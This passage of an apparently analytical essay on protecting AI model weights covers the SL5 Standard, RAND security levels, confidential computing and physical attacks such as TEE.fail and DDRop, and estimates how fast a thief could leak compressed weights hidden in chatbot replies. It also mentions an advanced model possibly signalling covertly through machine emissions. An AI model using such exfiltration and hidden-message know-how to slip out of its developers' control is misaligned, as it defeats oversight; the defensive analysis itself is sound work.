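### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard of 2026 is the most detailed attempt to combine a guarded exit with secure machines. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads. The task force has more than 50 participants from AI developers, chip suppliers, data centre operators and the national security world, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and trained staff, because developers who want the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 have to start on these measures now.

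The threat is the kind of top-priority state operation that defines SL5. The standard assumes that the attacking state might recruit employees, whom a private company can't vet as thoroughly as a government can. It might tamper with chips during manufacture, or take over the ordinary computer that each AI chip is plugged into. It might also plant hostile material in the data that developers bring in, including code written to fool the AI systems that review code.

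Staff and AI systems do research and run experiments in the outer part of the design, called the SL5 Network. It can span several sites but has no connection to outside networks. The inner parts, called Weight Enclaves, hold the protected models and the systems that need direct access to them, including those for training, fine-tuning and inference. A developer may have several enclaves, each within one building, but may not connect them directly over a network.

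An enclave runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers can still experiment freely in confined parts of the outer network, where a faulty or hostile program has no direct access to the weights. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must come from the most heavily vetted class of staff.

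Data leaving an enclave passes through hardware that limits its speed, and the standard adds monitoring for hidden messages and unusual traffic. Anything too large for the link has to leave on encrypted physical media, under guard. This exception is sensible for moving a model to a new site, but each use reopens the physical way out.

To stay within the limit, developers can reduce the amount of data that needs to leave. They can keep a model's private reasoning inside, send out only summaries of results, or have the protected model write a plan for weaker models outside to carry out. They can also move a system that uses a lot of data into the enclave.

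If the weights are not substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, the standard requires other controls. Some research would quickly produce outputs that large. Suppose a model has 100 layers with 16,384 internal values in each, and a researcher records them all at two bytes per value to study how the model works. Each token then produces about 3.3 megabytes of data, so a recording of 300,000 tokens is about as large as a 1-terabyte weight file. This is presumably why the standard places research on a model's internal workings inside the enclave.

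The larger difficulty is serving the public. The SL5 Network has no publicly accessible systems, so it can't be the back end of an ordinary chatbot without another way to get messages in and replies out. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could offer inference at SL5 at all. The standard also doesn't yet set the actual speed limits. For now, it suits a developer protecting a model used for internal research better than one serving a model to many customers.

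Incoming data gets more attention here than in the 2024 designs. Greenblatt set no limit on how much data could come in, but an attacker can send in a program that later steals the weights. The standard therefore requires developers to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it before letting it in. According to the standard, even the best available screening for hostile content is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

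### What RAND recommends at each level

RAND's 2024 benchmarks are broader and less tied to one layout. The higher levels include everything from the lower ones, and the measures closest to the weights develop like this:

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | A few central locations on dedicated machines | Isolated storage | A completely isolated network, except for production use |
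| Access to them | Only through restricted software | Specialised hardware for every outside interface | Very few connections, and supervision of everyone |
| Outgoing data | A yearly limit, as one of three options | Limits enforced by hardware | Rules that stop even approved staff taking out large amounts |
| Weights in use | Access only through approved interfaces | Confidential computing, where available | The same, with defences against side channels |
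| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Reducing the number of copies comes first because other measures can't protect a copy the developer has forgotten. At SL3, a researcher can no longer make a new copy without approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Employees who work with the weights then need a way to use them without being able to copy them. RAND gives three options. The first is a small set of functions that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's reply. Unsafe functions can be easy to miss. For example, a program could copy the whole file by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight.

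The second option lets researchers run any code they like on a server that can send out very little data, for example less than 1% of the size of the weights in a year. RAND suggests a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, which comes to 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a 1-terabyte model.

RAND's alternative example is much looser, with a limit of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher and perhaps 50 accounts. One account could remove 12 gigabytes a year, more than 1% of a 1-terabyte model, and all 50 could remove 600 gigabytes. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the full file. On that assumption, an attacker who took over all 50 accounts would have enough in two months. The figures are only illustrations, but they show why a limit has to apply to the whole site as well as to each person.

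The third option is an isolated room where researchers can do anything with the weights but can't bring in or take out electronic devices. It gives them the most freedom and is the hardest to expand.

A separate RAND table of controls is closer to ordinary corporate practice. It includes encryption, access based on job role, separate network segments, regular patching and storage on servers instead of personal devices, but it doesn't limit outgoing data. A company could follow all of it and still have nothing to slow down a thief who has compromised an inference server.

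The experts RAND interviewed agreed on the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. Given this disagreement, the SL4 and SL5 benchmarks are better read as informed proposals than as tested measures.

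### Keeping the weights unreadable in use

Encryption protects the weights on a stolen hard drive, because the thief also needs the key. It offers little protection on a running inference server, which has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder with full control of an ordinary server can read them from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The chip does the decryption itself, in an area of memory that the rest of the computer can't read. In outline, the process has four steps:

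1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate, well-protected machine.
2. When an AI chip starts up, it records which software it is running and signs the record with a secret that the manufacturer built into it. This is called attestation.
3. The key machine checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only this chip can open, and the chip decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

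An attacker who takes over the server's operating system then sees only encrypted data. This changes the earlier calculation about 10,000 machines, because a shared flaw in the operating system no longer exposes the weights. It also helps against hidden messages, because an intruder who can rewrite replies but can't read the weights can't hide them in the replies. A protected chip could also hold the seed, which the tests of recomputation suggest would make a thief much easier to catch.

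The remaining risk is that a flaw in the approved software could let the weights out, since the chip would still run that software. The SL5 Standard also warns that an attacker could combine several operations that are harmless individually. The computer that hosts the chip normally controls which tasks the chip runs and in what order, and an intruder might arrange them so that the results gradually reveal the weights. The standard suggests that the chip accept tasks only in an approved sequence, or run larger blocks of code that the developer has checked as a whole. It lists whether such checks are practical for real AI work as an open question.

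The general approach has unusually strong support. RAND found "overwhelming agreement" among its experts that confidential computing was the next strategic step, although in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for production use with large models. Nvidia now offers confidential modes on its Hopper and Blackwell chips. In addition to enabling such a mode, the SL5 Standard calls for encrypting all traffic between chips and protecting against tampering, but it says suitable chips may not be available in time. Buying every chip from one company creates another shared point of failure, and people with physical access to the chips have further ways to attack them.

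I still rank this above most other inner defences for a developer that already has the basics in place. It protects the weights on the machines where they are most likely to be stolen, and the developer doesn't have to find every flaw in the operating system first.

### How far developers have got

There is little public evidence. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were moving from SL2 to SL3, but said that some seemed to be well below that and that the industry was not on course to have SL5 available when it might need it. As an example of the problem at a company with a good reputation for security, Thiergart described an engineer who had left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.

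That estimate is now 18 months old, and developers have probably improved since. By October 2026, Anthropic had built prototypes of isolated environments, which are a step towards what RAND and the SL5 Standard describe. But these prototypes are for measuring lost productivity, and they fall far short of a network that holds every copy of a company's best model. Thiergart thought the work was about three years late when it began.

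### Whether AI makes the machines easier to secure

AI systems now find software flaws in large numbers, which could help attackers or defenders. Eclypsium reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 271 flaws in Firefox during tests with Mozilla, the browser's maker. Partly because of AI-assisted analysis, Microsoft fixed more than 500 flaws in its products in the first five months of 2026, which put it on course to exceed its full-year record.

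A repair protects against attackers only once it is installed on the machines, and that is going badly. In 2025, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers already use, down from 38% the year before, according to Eclypsium's summary of the Verizon data. The median repair took 43 days, up from 32, and the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to repair. Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI for the rise in successful attacks, as CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) explains, though new models will probably make the problem worse.

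Sometimes there is no patch to install. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began using a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch came out. The number of reported flaws is also a problem. Eclypsium notes that in April 2026 NIST announced it would stop adding detailed analysis to most entries in the US national database of software flaws, because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Security teams that relied on those entries now face more flaws without a severity score.

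An AI developer is better placed to find and fix software flaws than the typical company in these figures. It controls its own inference servers, which run much the same software, so it can build a corrected version once and install it everywhere. It also has early access to the best tools for finding flaws. But it depends on suppliers for chip drivers and firmware, and it loses capacity whenever it takes servers out of service for an update.

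Keeping capable attackers out of every machine will probably get harder over the next year or two, because finding flaws has sped up more than fixing them. In the longer term, the difficulty depends on how much code there is. New flaws keep appearing in a program that grows every week, but if a program is small and rarely changes, AI tools may eventually find all its flaws, or help engineers prove that none of a given kind remain.

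This favours a simple device at the exit, but it equally favours inference servers with most of their software removed. The main theme of RAND's SL3 is reducing the "attack surface", the software and equipment that an attacker can reach. By SL4, RAND wants the attack surface small enough for people to review all the critical parts, often by hand. At SL5, it also wants mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed.

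## Can the physical way out be closed?

A thief who can carry a drive past the guards doesn't need the network. Karvonen's 2024 post assumes perfect physical security, which is useful for studying the network exit but doesn't describe any real building. People have to enter a data centre to repair it, equipment has to arrive, and power and cooling have to pass through the walls. A developer can only reduce what crosses the boundary and make each crossing harder to misuse.

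### Pocket drives and faint signals

The physical ways out differ greatly in capacity. A pocket-sized portable drive can hold several terabytes, enough for a model with a few trillion parameters at 8 bits each. Grok-5 would take up 12 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which would still fit on a handful of these drives.

Radio emission is at the other extreme. All electronic equipment gives off weak radio signals, and malicious software can vary them to send data to a receiver outside. If such a leak ran at 1,000 bits per second, a 1-terabyte file (8 trillion bits) would take about 250 years to send.

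| Way out | Assumed speed | Time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from one machine | 1,000 bits per second | about 250 years |
| Emissions from 1,000 machines at once | 1 million bits per second | about 3 months |
| Copying to a portable drive | 1 gigabyte per second | about 17 minutes |

The first speed is an assumption, and the second row shows how much the estimated time depends on it. To reach the second speed, a thief would need control of 1,000 machines and a receiver that could tell their signals apart, which seems very hard but is not physically impossible. Compressing the weights by the 16- to 100-fold that Brown and colleagues report would also cut the time, from 250 years to between 2.5 and 16.

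The size of the weights therefore protects them well against leaks through faint signals but hardly at all against someone carrying out a drive. It also doesn't protect small secrets, such as the key that decrypts a stolen drive. That key may be only 256 bits long, which would take about a quarter of a second to send at 1,000 bits per second. A thief could carry out an encrypted copy of the weights and get the key by radio, so a developer still has a reason to block emissions that are too slow to carry the weights.

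### A building that only people leave

Greenblatt of Redwood Research sketched a building with a single entrance, which even the electricity and data cables pass through. Once the site is in use, nothing leaves except people, and guards search them with metal detectors and X-rays. Greenblatt notes that a storage device without metal could still get through, but thinks forcing thieves to use something so exotic would help a lot. The searches may be practical because a data centre might need few maintenance visits.

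The rule that only people leave also applies to broken drives, which must stay inside or go through a shredder on the premises. An ordinary data centre may send a failed drive back to its maker or to a recycling firm, perhaps with readable data on it.

These restrictions start only when training starts. Until then the building contains no weights, so builders and suppliers can come and go freely. Greenblatt also suggests training the model at a separate site with stricter limits, then carrying the finished weights to the site that serves users, which requires separate guards for the journey.

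Letting people come and go freely before training starts saves money but gives an attacker time to prepare. Greenblatt lists three physical attacks that would remain possible: drilling through the walls, smuggling storage devices out with staff, and hiding a small robot in the building during construction that later drills its way out with the data. A transmitter hidden inside a server rack would exploit the same gap as the robot and seems more plausible. During construction, a developer can skip searching people on their way out but should still check what they bring in.

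### Rules for rooms that hold government secrets

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* starts from rules that already exist. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), issued by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, governs the rooms in which agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The standard applies a subset of these rules to what it calls Red Zones, the areas that contain any machine with network access to protected information:

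- **Walls.** The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with no gaps, including where pipes and power lines enter. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them.
- **Doors.** People pass through a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect anyone following close behind.
- **Alarms.** Sensors cover every entry point and any movement inside. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers.
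- **Signals.** Shielding blocks radio emission, and special equipment smooths the power supply so that nobody can read activity from the power line. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed.

The racks that process protected models also get their own shielding. It must weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, so that only one ten-billionth of their power gets through. The SL5 Standard also justifies this shielding on the grounds that an advanced AI model might learn to communicate secretly by varying a machine's emissions.

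Most commercial sites are probably far from this. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current standards outside classified settings rarely recommend enough control of emissions.

The government rules also don't fully fit AI data centres. They were written for rooms where people read and discuss secrets, but an AI data centre draws huge amounts of power, needs constant cooling and contains thousands of parts that fail. The SL5 Standard says the rules may need updating for such buildings. It does not specify how to separate shared power, cooling and fire-suppression systems, or whether isolating protected models requires a separate rack, room or building.

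Another difference is that a government body inspects and accredits a government facility, while under the standard the company's own chief security officer or site manager would do both. One of the standard's open questions is whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt it, because the person certifying the building works for a company that loses money every day it stands idle.

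### Bribed and coerced staff

Walls and alarms do little to stop a technician who is authorised to be inside. The SL5 Standard allows only the most heavily vetted class of staff into a Red Zone without an escort, and requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers' engineers, must be escorted continuously and have their actions logged.

Making technicians work in random pairs delays a thief who has bribed two of them, but a state willing to spend years on an operation can wait. Suppose a site has 100 technicians who all work every day. The chance that the two bribed technicians are paired on a given day is 1 in 99, so the thief should expect an opportunity about once every 99 working days.

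If staff work in random groups of five, as Greenblatt suggested, and the thief has bribed five of them, the chance that all five land in the same group on a given day is about 1 in 3.8 million. That is a large improvement, but the calculation assumes that a single honest colleague in the group will always notice a theft. People get bored, and someone can palm a small drive while the others look at a cable. A corrupt manager who draws up the rota could also put the five together.

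Vetting is meant to make bribery less likely. Staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and the company interviews the references of those in the two highest classes. It rescreens staff in the lowest class every 18 months and those in the highest every 13 months. Staff in the higher classes must also report foreign contacts and travel plans, and those with the most access accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company.

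The SL5 Standard calls private vetting "inherently limited" and asks whether companies will need the government's help. A company can use only the records it can legally see. State laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it can monitor employees. The task force has not settled how to vet foreign citizens to the same standard.

Coercion is harder still to screen for, because an employee can pass every check honestly and face a threat to their family the following month. According to the NIST guidance reproduced in the standard, ongoing signs of discontent or conflict with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. Those signs may help to identify a resentful employee but are less likely to reveal that someone is being threatened. Group work and searches protect better against coercion because they don't depend on anyone's motives.

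### Equipment altered before delivery

Searching people on the way out doesn't help if the thief's device arrived inside a server. The SL5 Standard warns that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture could install a back door that bypasses every other protection. Developers are supposed to buy from approved manufacturers, pass their security requirements down to subcontractors, and inspect critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They also test a sample of AI chips to confirm that the security features work.

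Testing a random sample of chips works well for finding faults that affect many of them, but it can easily miss a fault that affects only a few. If an attacker has altered 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 and the developer tests 100 at random, the chance of picking any altered chip is about 10%, and the test must then recognise the alteration. A hidden device still needs a way to get the data out, so shielding and a cap on network traffic remain useful even when an inspection has missed it.

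Shipments of data centre equipment are vulnerable on the road, and thieves stole from them repeatedly in 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, cites NBC's finding that thefts in transit have cost more than $100 million since June. In one case, a driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a site in Georgia, and the trailer was found days later with $13 million of its cargo missing. Morales (2026), in *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists*, reports that the authorities recovered about $1 million of equipment and $300,000 of copper wire at a truck stop near Chicago. Some stolen hardware goes to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*.

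These were thefts of equipment on its way to data centres, and new servers contain no weights. The October 2026 intrusion at Fireworks AI, which did expose incomplete weights, began with a hacked cloud provider. The truck thefts are therefore weak evidence of how well data centres guard their doors. They show that outsiders can get hold of a shipment, even one with an escort. A state that wanted to alter the equipment instead of selling it would have to return it without anyone noticing, which is harder.

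Public reports are also a poor guide to how often anyone has tried to carry weights out of a building. Copying a file onto a drive leaves the original in place, so a developer might never learn that it had happened.

### Physical attacks on protected chips

Confidential computing, described in the previous section, is supposed to keep the weights unreadable even to someone who controls the server. Recent research shows that it doesn't reliably protect them from someone who can open the server's case.

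In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the protected modes of current Intel and AMD server processors that uses a small device placed inside the machine. SecurityWeek reports that the attack can also undermine Nvidia's protected mode for AI chips, because it extracts the secrets a server uses to prove it is running in a protected state. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack is cheap and simple and can be completed within three minutes. In a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual says it costs about $1,000 and takes about 15 minutes.

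A second attack, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), followed in September 2026. It used a device with $159 of parts to interfere with protected memory on Intel and AMD servers. On Intel servers, it could make a machine running hostile software pass as a trusted one. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it was the first such attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date Intel system, rather than only read data from it.

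Faking a machine's identity matters most for weights, because the developer's key machine would then send the thief the decryption key. The thief would still have to get the readable weights out of the building, which is easy only for someone who can carry a drive past the search.

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope for its products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason.

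Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat these modes are supposed to counter. De Meulemeester and colleagues similarly argue that the technology is meant to protect customers even from the cloud company that owns the servers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, however, argues that the attacks confirm AMD was right to exclude physical attacks from its promises. Under AMD's model, customers have to trust whoever hosts a running machine not to tamper with it.

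The manufacturers are right about what they promised, though many customers expected more, as the critics say. How much these attacks matter for weight theft depends on who owns the building. They require physical access as well as control of the server's software, so a hacker in another country can't carry them out alone. At a developer's own guarded site, confidential computing still protects against that hacker, and the walls and searches deal with physical access. A customer using someone else's site has to rely on the host for both.

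A fix for the weakness behind the 2025 attacks is some way off. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), it would require changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, so a software update is not enough. Stronger designs are possible. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that AMD announced chips built to resist physical tampering in November 2026, but they are for devices outside data centres.

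AI chips have a further gap. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that Nvidia's protected mode leaves the weights unencrypted in the chip's own memory and relies on access controls to limit which programs can read them. Encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much. The chip's memory is harder to reach than the server's main memory because it sits in the same package as the chip's processor. However, the SL5 Standard notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server processor's protected mode, which researchers have broken. The standard therefore calls for AI chips that control their own memory, detect tampering and, where appropriate, erase what they hold.

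### Sites run by another company

Many developers run their models in buildings owned by a cloud company, whose technicians they cannot vet or search. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the people who could get the brief access their attack needs include technicians, contractors, anyone who handles parts in transit, and authorities who can compel a company to let them in.

The largest cloud companies guard their sites well. According to the Ritual engineer's post, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks, six layers of physical access control and a policy of destroying old drives. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends hosting sensitive work with a neutral company that has no reason to attack either side, and adds that cloud companies often keep their buildings' locations secret. A big provider may well have better guards than a young AI company could organise.

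But the host's good intentions don't protect a customer from one bribed technician. The customer also can't easily check where its machine is. According to the Ritual engineer, the usual cryptographic proof from an Intel chip in Google's cloud shows that the chip is genuine, but not that it is in Google's building. Google could add a signature confirming the location, and Intel has published a format for one. Microsoft's cloud already provides something similar, but it relies on more software that customers can't fully inspect.

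A government can compel a data centre operator to grant access, which is less likely to be noticed than bribery. The Ritual engineer notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records from companies and forbid them to tell the customer. Because the letters demand records rather than models, the figure is little evidence of the risk to weights. Compelled access is still a real problem, especially for a developer that rents machines in a country whose government it thinks is likely to steal its weights.

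### Links between sites

A developer with several sites has several boundaries to guard, and a thief can choose the weakest. Under the SL5 Standard, the protected network can include distant data centres and offices (its example is an office in San Francisco), but each one must meet all the same physical requirements.

A link to an office gives a thief who has slowly leaked data out of an enclave more doors to carry it through, including that of an ordinary-looking office where far more people come and go. The weights still can't get out at full speed, because the standard limits how fast data can leave the enclaves that hold them.

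Cables that carry traffic out of an enclave's secure area must run through hardened conduit with alarms, even when the traffic is encrypted, which is stricter than the usual government rule. This is practical between neighbouring buildings but would be extremely expensive across a continent. The SL5 Standard leaves open whether any long-distance connection can be secure enough against the leading states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

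The physical way out may have to stay open if developers train one model across several sites and need to move large amounts of data between them by hand. The standard gives the speculative example of carrying training updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives. If those updates contain one number for every weight, each delivery is about the size of the model. Guards would then have to let a drive with enough capacity to hold the whole model through the door every day, and make sure it was the right one.

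## How much data must a thief move, and how long does it take?

A thief who can't carry a drive past the guards has to send the weights over the network, probably as hidden messages in ordinary replies. Brown and colleagues estimate how long that would take with one formula:

days = size of the compressed weights ÷ (output per user per day × accounts held × share of output usable for hiding)

In this scenario, the attacker already controls an inference server and can read the weights. Accomplices with customer accounts collect the server's replies. The site inspects outgoing traffic and blocks anything that doesn't look like a normal reply.

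### Working through the formula

The paper's inputs describe a theft of something like GPT-4:

- The model has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, which makes 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 terabytes.
- Each user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits.
- The thief holds 200,000 accounts. This is 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, the most that the researchers think could be fake without arousing suspicion.
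- A tenth of the output can carry stolen data, because an earlier study hid up to 5 bits in a word and an average word takes up 40.

The accomplices therefore collect 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, or 600 megabytes. At that rate, collecting the full weights takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. If the thief first compresses the weights 32-fold, collecting them takes about 188 days.

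The chance of finishing before anyone notices is (1 − *p*) raised to the number of days, where *p* is the daily chance of detection. The paper sets *p* at 0.1%:

| What each user receives per day | Copy | Days | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | Full | 6,000 | 0.2% |
| Ten pages of text | 32 times smaller | 188 | 83% |
| Text and one image | Full | 118 | 89% |
| Text and one image | 32 times smaller | 3.7 | 99.6% |

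Images matter so much because one 1.5-megabyte image is as large as 50 days of text. Half an hour of speech per user per day would cut the time for the full copy to six days, and half an hour of video would cut it to less than four hours.

These faster times apply only if the compromised server can alter the images or sound. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model's servers physically separate from the systems that assemble the final output. The language model might then send a short description to a separate image generator, and a thief could hide the language model's weights only in that description. This doesn't help if the model generates the images itself.

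The assumption of 200,000 accounts looks generous to the thief. Fox News reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Those accounts were for copying the model's abilities, not for receiving stolen weights, but they show how many accounts a large operation can involve. With 24,000 accounts, the theft would take more than four years instead of 188 days. A thief could compensate by requesting more text per account, since ten pages a day is very little for a business customer. A defender should therefore track how much text each group of related accounts receives, as well as the number of accounts.

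The detection rate is the least certain input, and the paper calls it "highly situational". At 0.1% a day, an intruder has an even chance of going undetected for almost two years. If the developer could raise the rate to 1%, the chance of completing the 188-day theft would fall from 83% to 15%, but the chance of completing the 3.7-day theft would still be 96%. The formula uses the same rate however much the thief sends, a limitation Brown and colleagues acknowledge. A thief who sends more each day finishes sooner but is probably easier to spot.

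### How small can a useful copy be?

Compressing the weights 32-fold makes them 32 times faster to steal, so the time a theft takes depends heavily on whether such a small copy still works. A company that serves a model needs weights it can run quickly, which limits how far it can compress them, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training.

Brown and colleagues tested this on two open Qwen2 models from Alibaba. They measured the repaired copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%:

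| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU before | MMLU after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.03 | 8 times | 56.5 | 55.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.15 | 14 times | 56.5 | 54.9 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.58 | 28 times | 56.5 | 48.4 | 8.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.01 | 5 times | 70.5 | 65.5 | 5.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | 2.26 | 7 times | 70.5 | 61.2 | 9.3 |
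| 7 billion parameters | 1.5 | 11 times | 70.5 | 48.5 | 22.0 |

The paper bases its claim of 16-fold compression without loss on the second row, where the actual ratio is just under 14. That copy was worse than the original at predicting ordinary web text, with perplexity rising from about 27 to 40. At 8-fold compression, perplexity barely changed.

The 7-billion-parameter model did much worse, losing more than 9 points at only 7-fold compression and about half of its advantage over guessing at 11-fold. This may be partly because its repair used 50 million tokens of training, compared with 1 billion for the smaller model. A well-funded thief could afford far more training than either model received.

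The theft-time estimates use 32-fold compression, or half a bit per parameter, which is more compression than in any test in the table. In the nearest test, at 0.58 bits, the small model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The paper calls its assumption an extreme level that still leaves "nontrivial performance". That is a fair description, but nontrivial performance is a much lower standard than a working copy of the original.

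The most alarming figure is 160-fold compression, to 0.1 bits per parameter, for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. That would reduce 140 gigabytes of weights to less than 1 gigabyte. But the researchers measured only how far the compressed weights differed from the originals. They lacked the computing resources to run full evaluations of the compressed Llama models, and a small average error in the weights doesn't guarantee good answers. They found that larger models had lower errors at the same compression, so a frontier model may well compress better than the two in the table. This has not been measured, but the possibility is a reason for caution.

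The tests support about 8- to 14-fold compression at best for a thief who wants to keep nearly all of the model's ability. They don't cover long programming tasks or research, which account for much of a leading model's value to a thief and may degrade more than multiple-choice answers when the weights are compressed. The savings are also smaller if the server already stores the weights compactly. An 8-fold reduction from 16 bits per parameter is only a 2-fold reduction from a file that uses 4.

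### Changing the weights to hinder a thief

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the weights. The first makes the weights harder to compress by training the model further with a penalty on patterns shared between rows of numbers. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this made a compressed copy of the same accuracy 3% to 10% larger. By the formula, that would extend a 188-day theft to between 193 and 206 days.

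The second is the regular shuffling of the weights that Greenblatt also suggested, which keeps pieces copied on different days from fitting together. Buck Shlegeris proposed a version of this in 2023, along with a way for an attacker to defeat it by converting each piece to a standard form. In the 2026 tests, the researchers recovered a single layer after only tens of training steps, although recovering the whole model at once was much harder. Adding random noise to the weights raised the attacker's reconstruction error by nearly half, but it lowered the MMLU score by 6%, and a capable attacker could probably filter it out. The researchers conclude that changing the layout is not enough by itself.

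The third defence is a forensic watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records where and when the developer made that copy. It holds 128 bits and takes about a tenth of a second to add to a layer. If a stolen model turns up, the owner can read the mark to learn which data centre or server it came from, and use the mark as evidence in court.

In tests, the watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, and the researchers consider it their most promising defence. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it. To repair compressed models, they trained on between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, at least 40 times as many as in the watermark test. It is therefore uncertain whether the watermark would survive the kind of theft the paper describes.

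A watermark also doesn't slow the theft, and the owner needs access to the stolen weights to read it. It could help against a company that publishes or sells a stolen model, but much less against a government that runs one in secret. It still seems worth adding because it takes so few resources.

### Adding the verifier's limit

Recomputing replies on a trusted machine reduces the share of output that a thief can use. Rinberg and colleagues put the remaining share below 0.5% for their best-known result. The formula's 0.1 should not be replaced with 0.005, because the 0.5% is a share of the roughly 16 bits needed to specify any token, while the 0.1 is a share of the text stored as plain characters, which takes about 36 bits per token.

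Ten pages contain 5,000 words, or about 6,700 tokens. Under the formula, each user's text can carry 24,000 stolen bits, or 3.6 bits per token. The verifier's limit is 0.5% of 16 bits per token, or 0.08, which is 45 times lower. The careless substitution would have made it only 20 times lower.

The formula's rate is itself too high for a careful thief. Chatbot replies that look statistically normal can hide at most about 1.4 bits per token on average. Accomplices who choose their own prompts could ask for freer writing with more room, so 1.4 is a reasonable middle case rather than a firm limit. With the same model and 200,000 accounts:

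| Hidden bits per token | Full copy | Copy 32 times smaller | Tokens needed for the smaller copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (the formula's share) | 16 years | 188 days | 250 billion |
| 1.4 (replies look normal) | 42 years | 16 months | 640 billion |
| 0.08 (the verifier's limit) | 740 years | 23 years | 11 trillion |

If the verifier performs as well as in those tests, stealing the weights through text-only output is impractical at the assumed scale. But a rich thief could buy more replies. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the 11 trillion tokens in the last row would cost about $110 million, which is within the budget RAND gives for the most capable states. To finish in 100 days, the thief would have to buy about 110 billion tokens a day.

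The verifier therefore makes the theft expensive and easier to notice, but not impossible. A developer might take months to notice an extra billion tokens a day spread over many accounts, but should notice a hundred billion. This assumes somebody adds up purchases across accounts, resellers and cloud platforms.

### Does a model still write less than it weighs?

The 2024 case for a strict egress cap depended on the assumption that a leading model's total output, when heavily compressed, would be smaller than its weights. We can now check this assumption against published traffic figures.

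OpenAI (2025) reported in October 2025 that its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, processed 6 billion tokens a minute. Google's figure that month was 7 billion, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). It grew to 10 billion the next quarter and more than 16 billion the quarter after that, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). By October 2026 it was nearly 32 billion, up 40% in three months, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

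Thirty-two billion tokens a minute is 46 trillion a day. These are tokens that the models process, so they probably include prompts, which are usually much longer than the replies. The figure also leaves out Google's own products, such as the Gemini app. Since Google doesn't give the share that leaves as replies, here are six months of API output under two assumptions:

| Share that leaves as replies | At 1.4 bits per token | At 0.1 bits per token |
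|---|---|---|
| 10% | 147 TB | 10 TB |
| 1% | 15 TB | 1 TB |

The best lossless compression so far achieves 1.4 bits, and 0.1 is the rate hoped for in the 2024 proposal. At 10%, Google's API would output the eight billion short books from the 2024 calculation in about 174 days. That calculation treated the books as an absurdly large amount of text.

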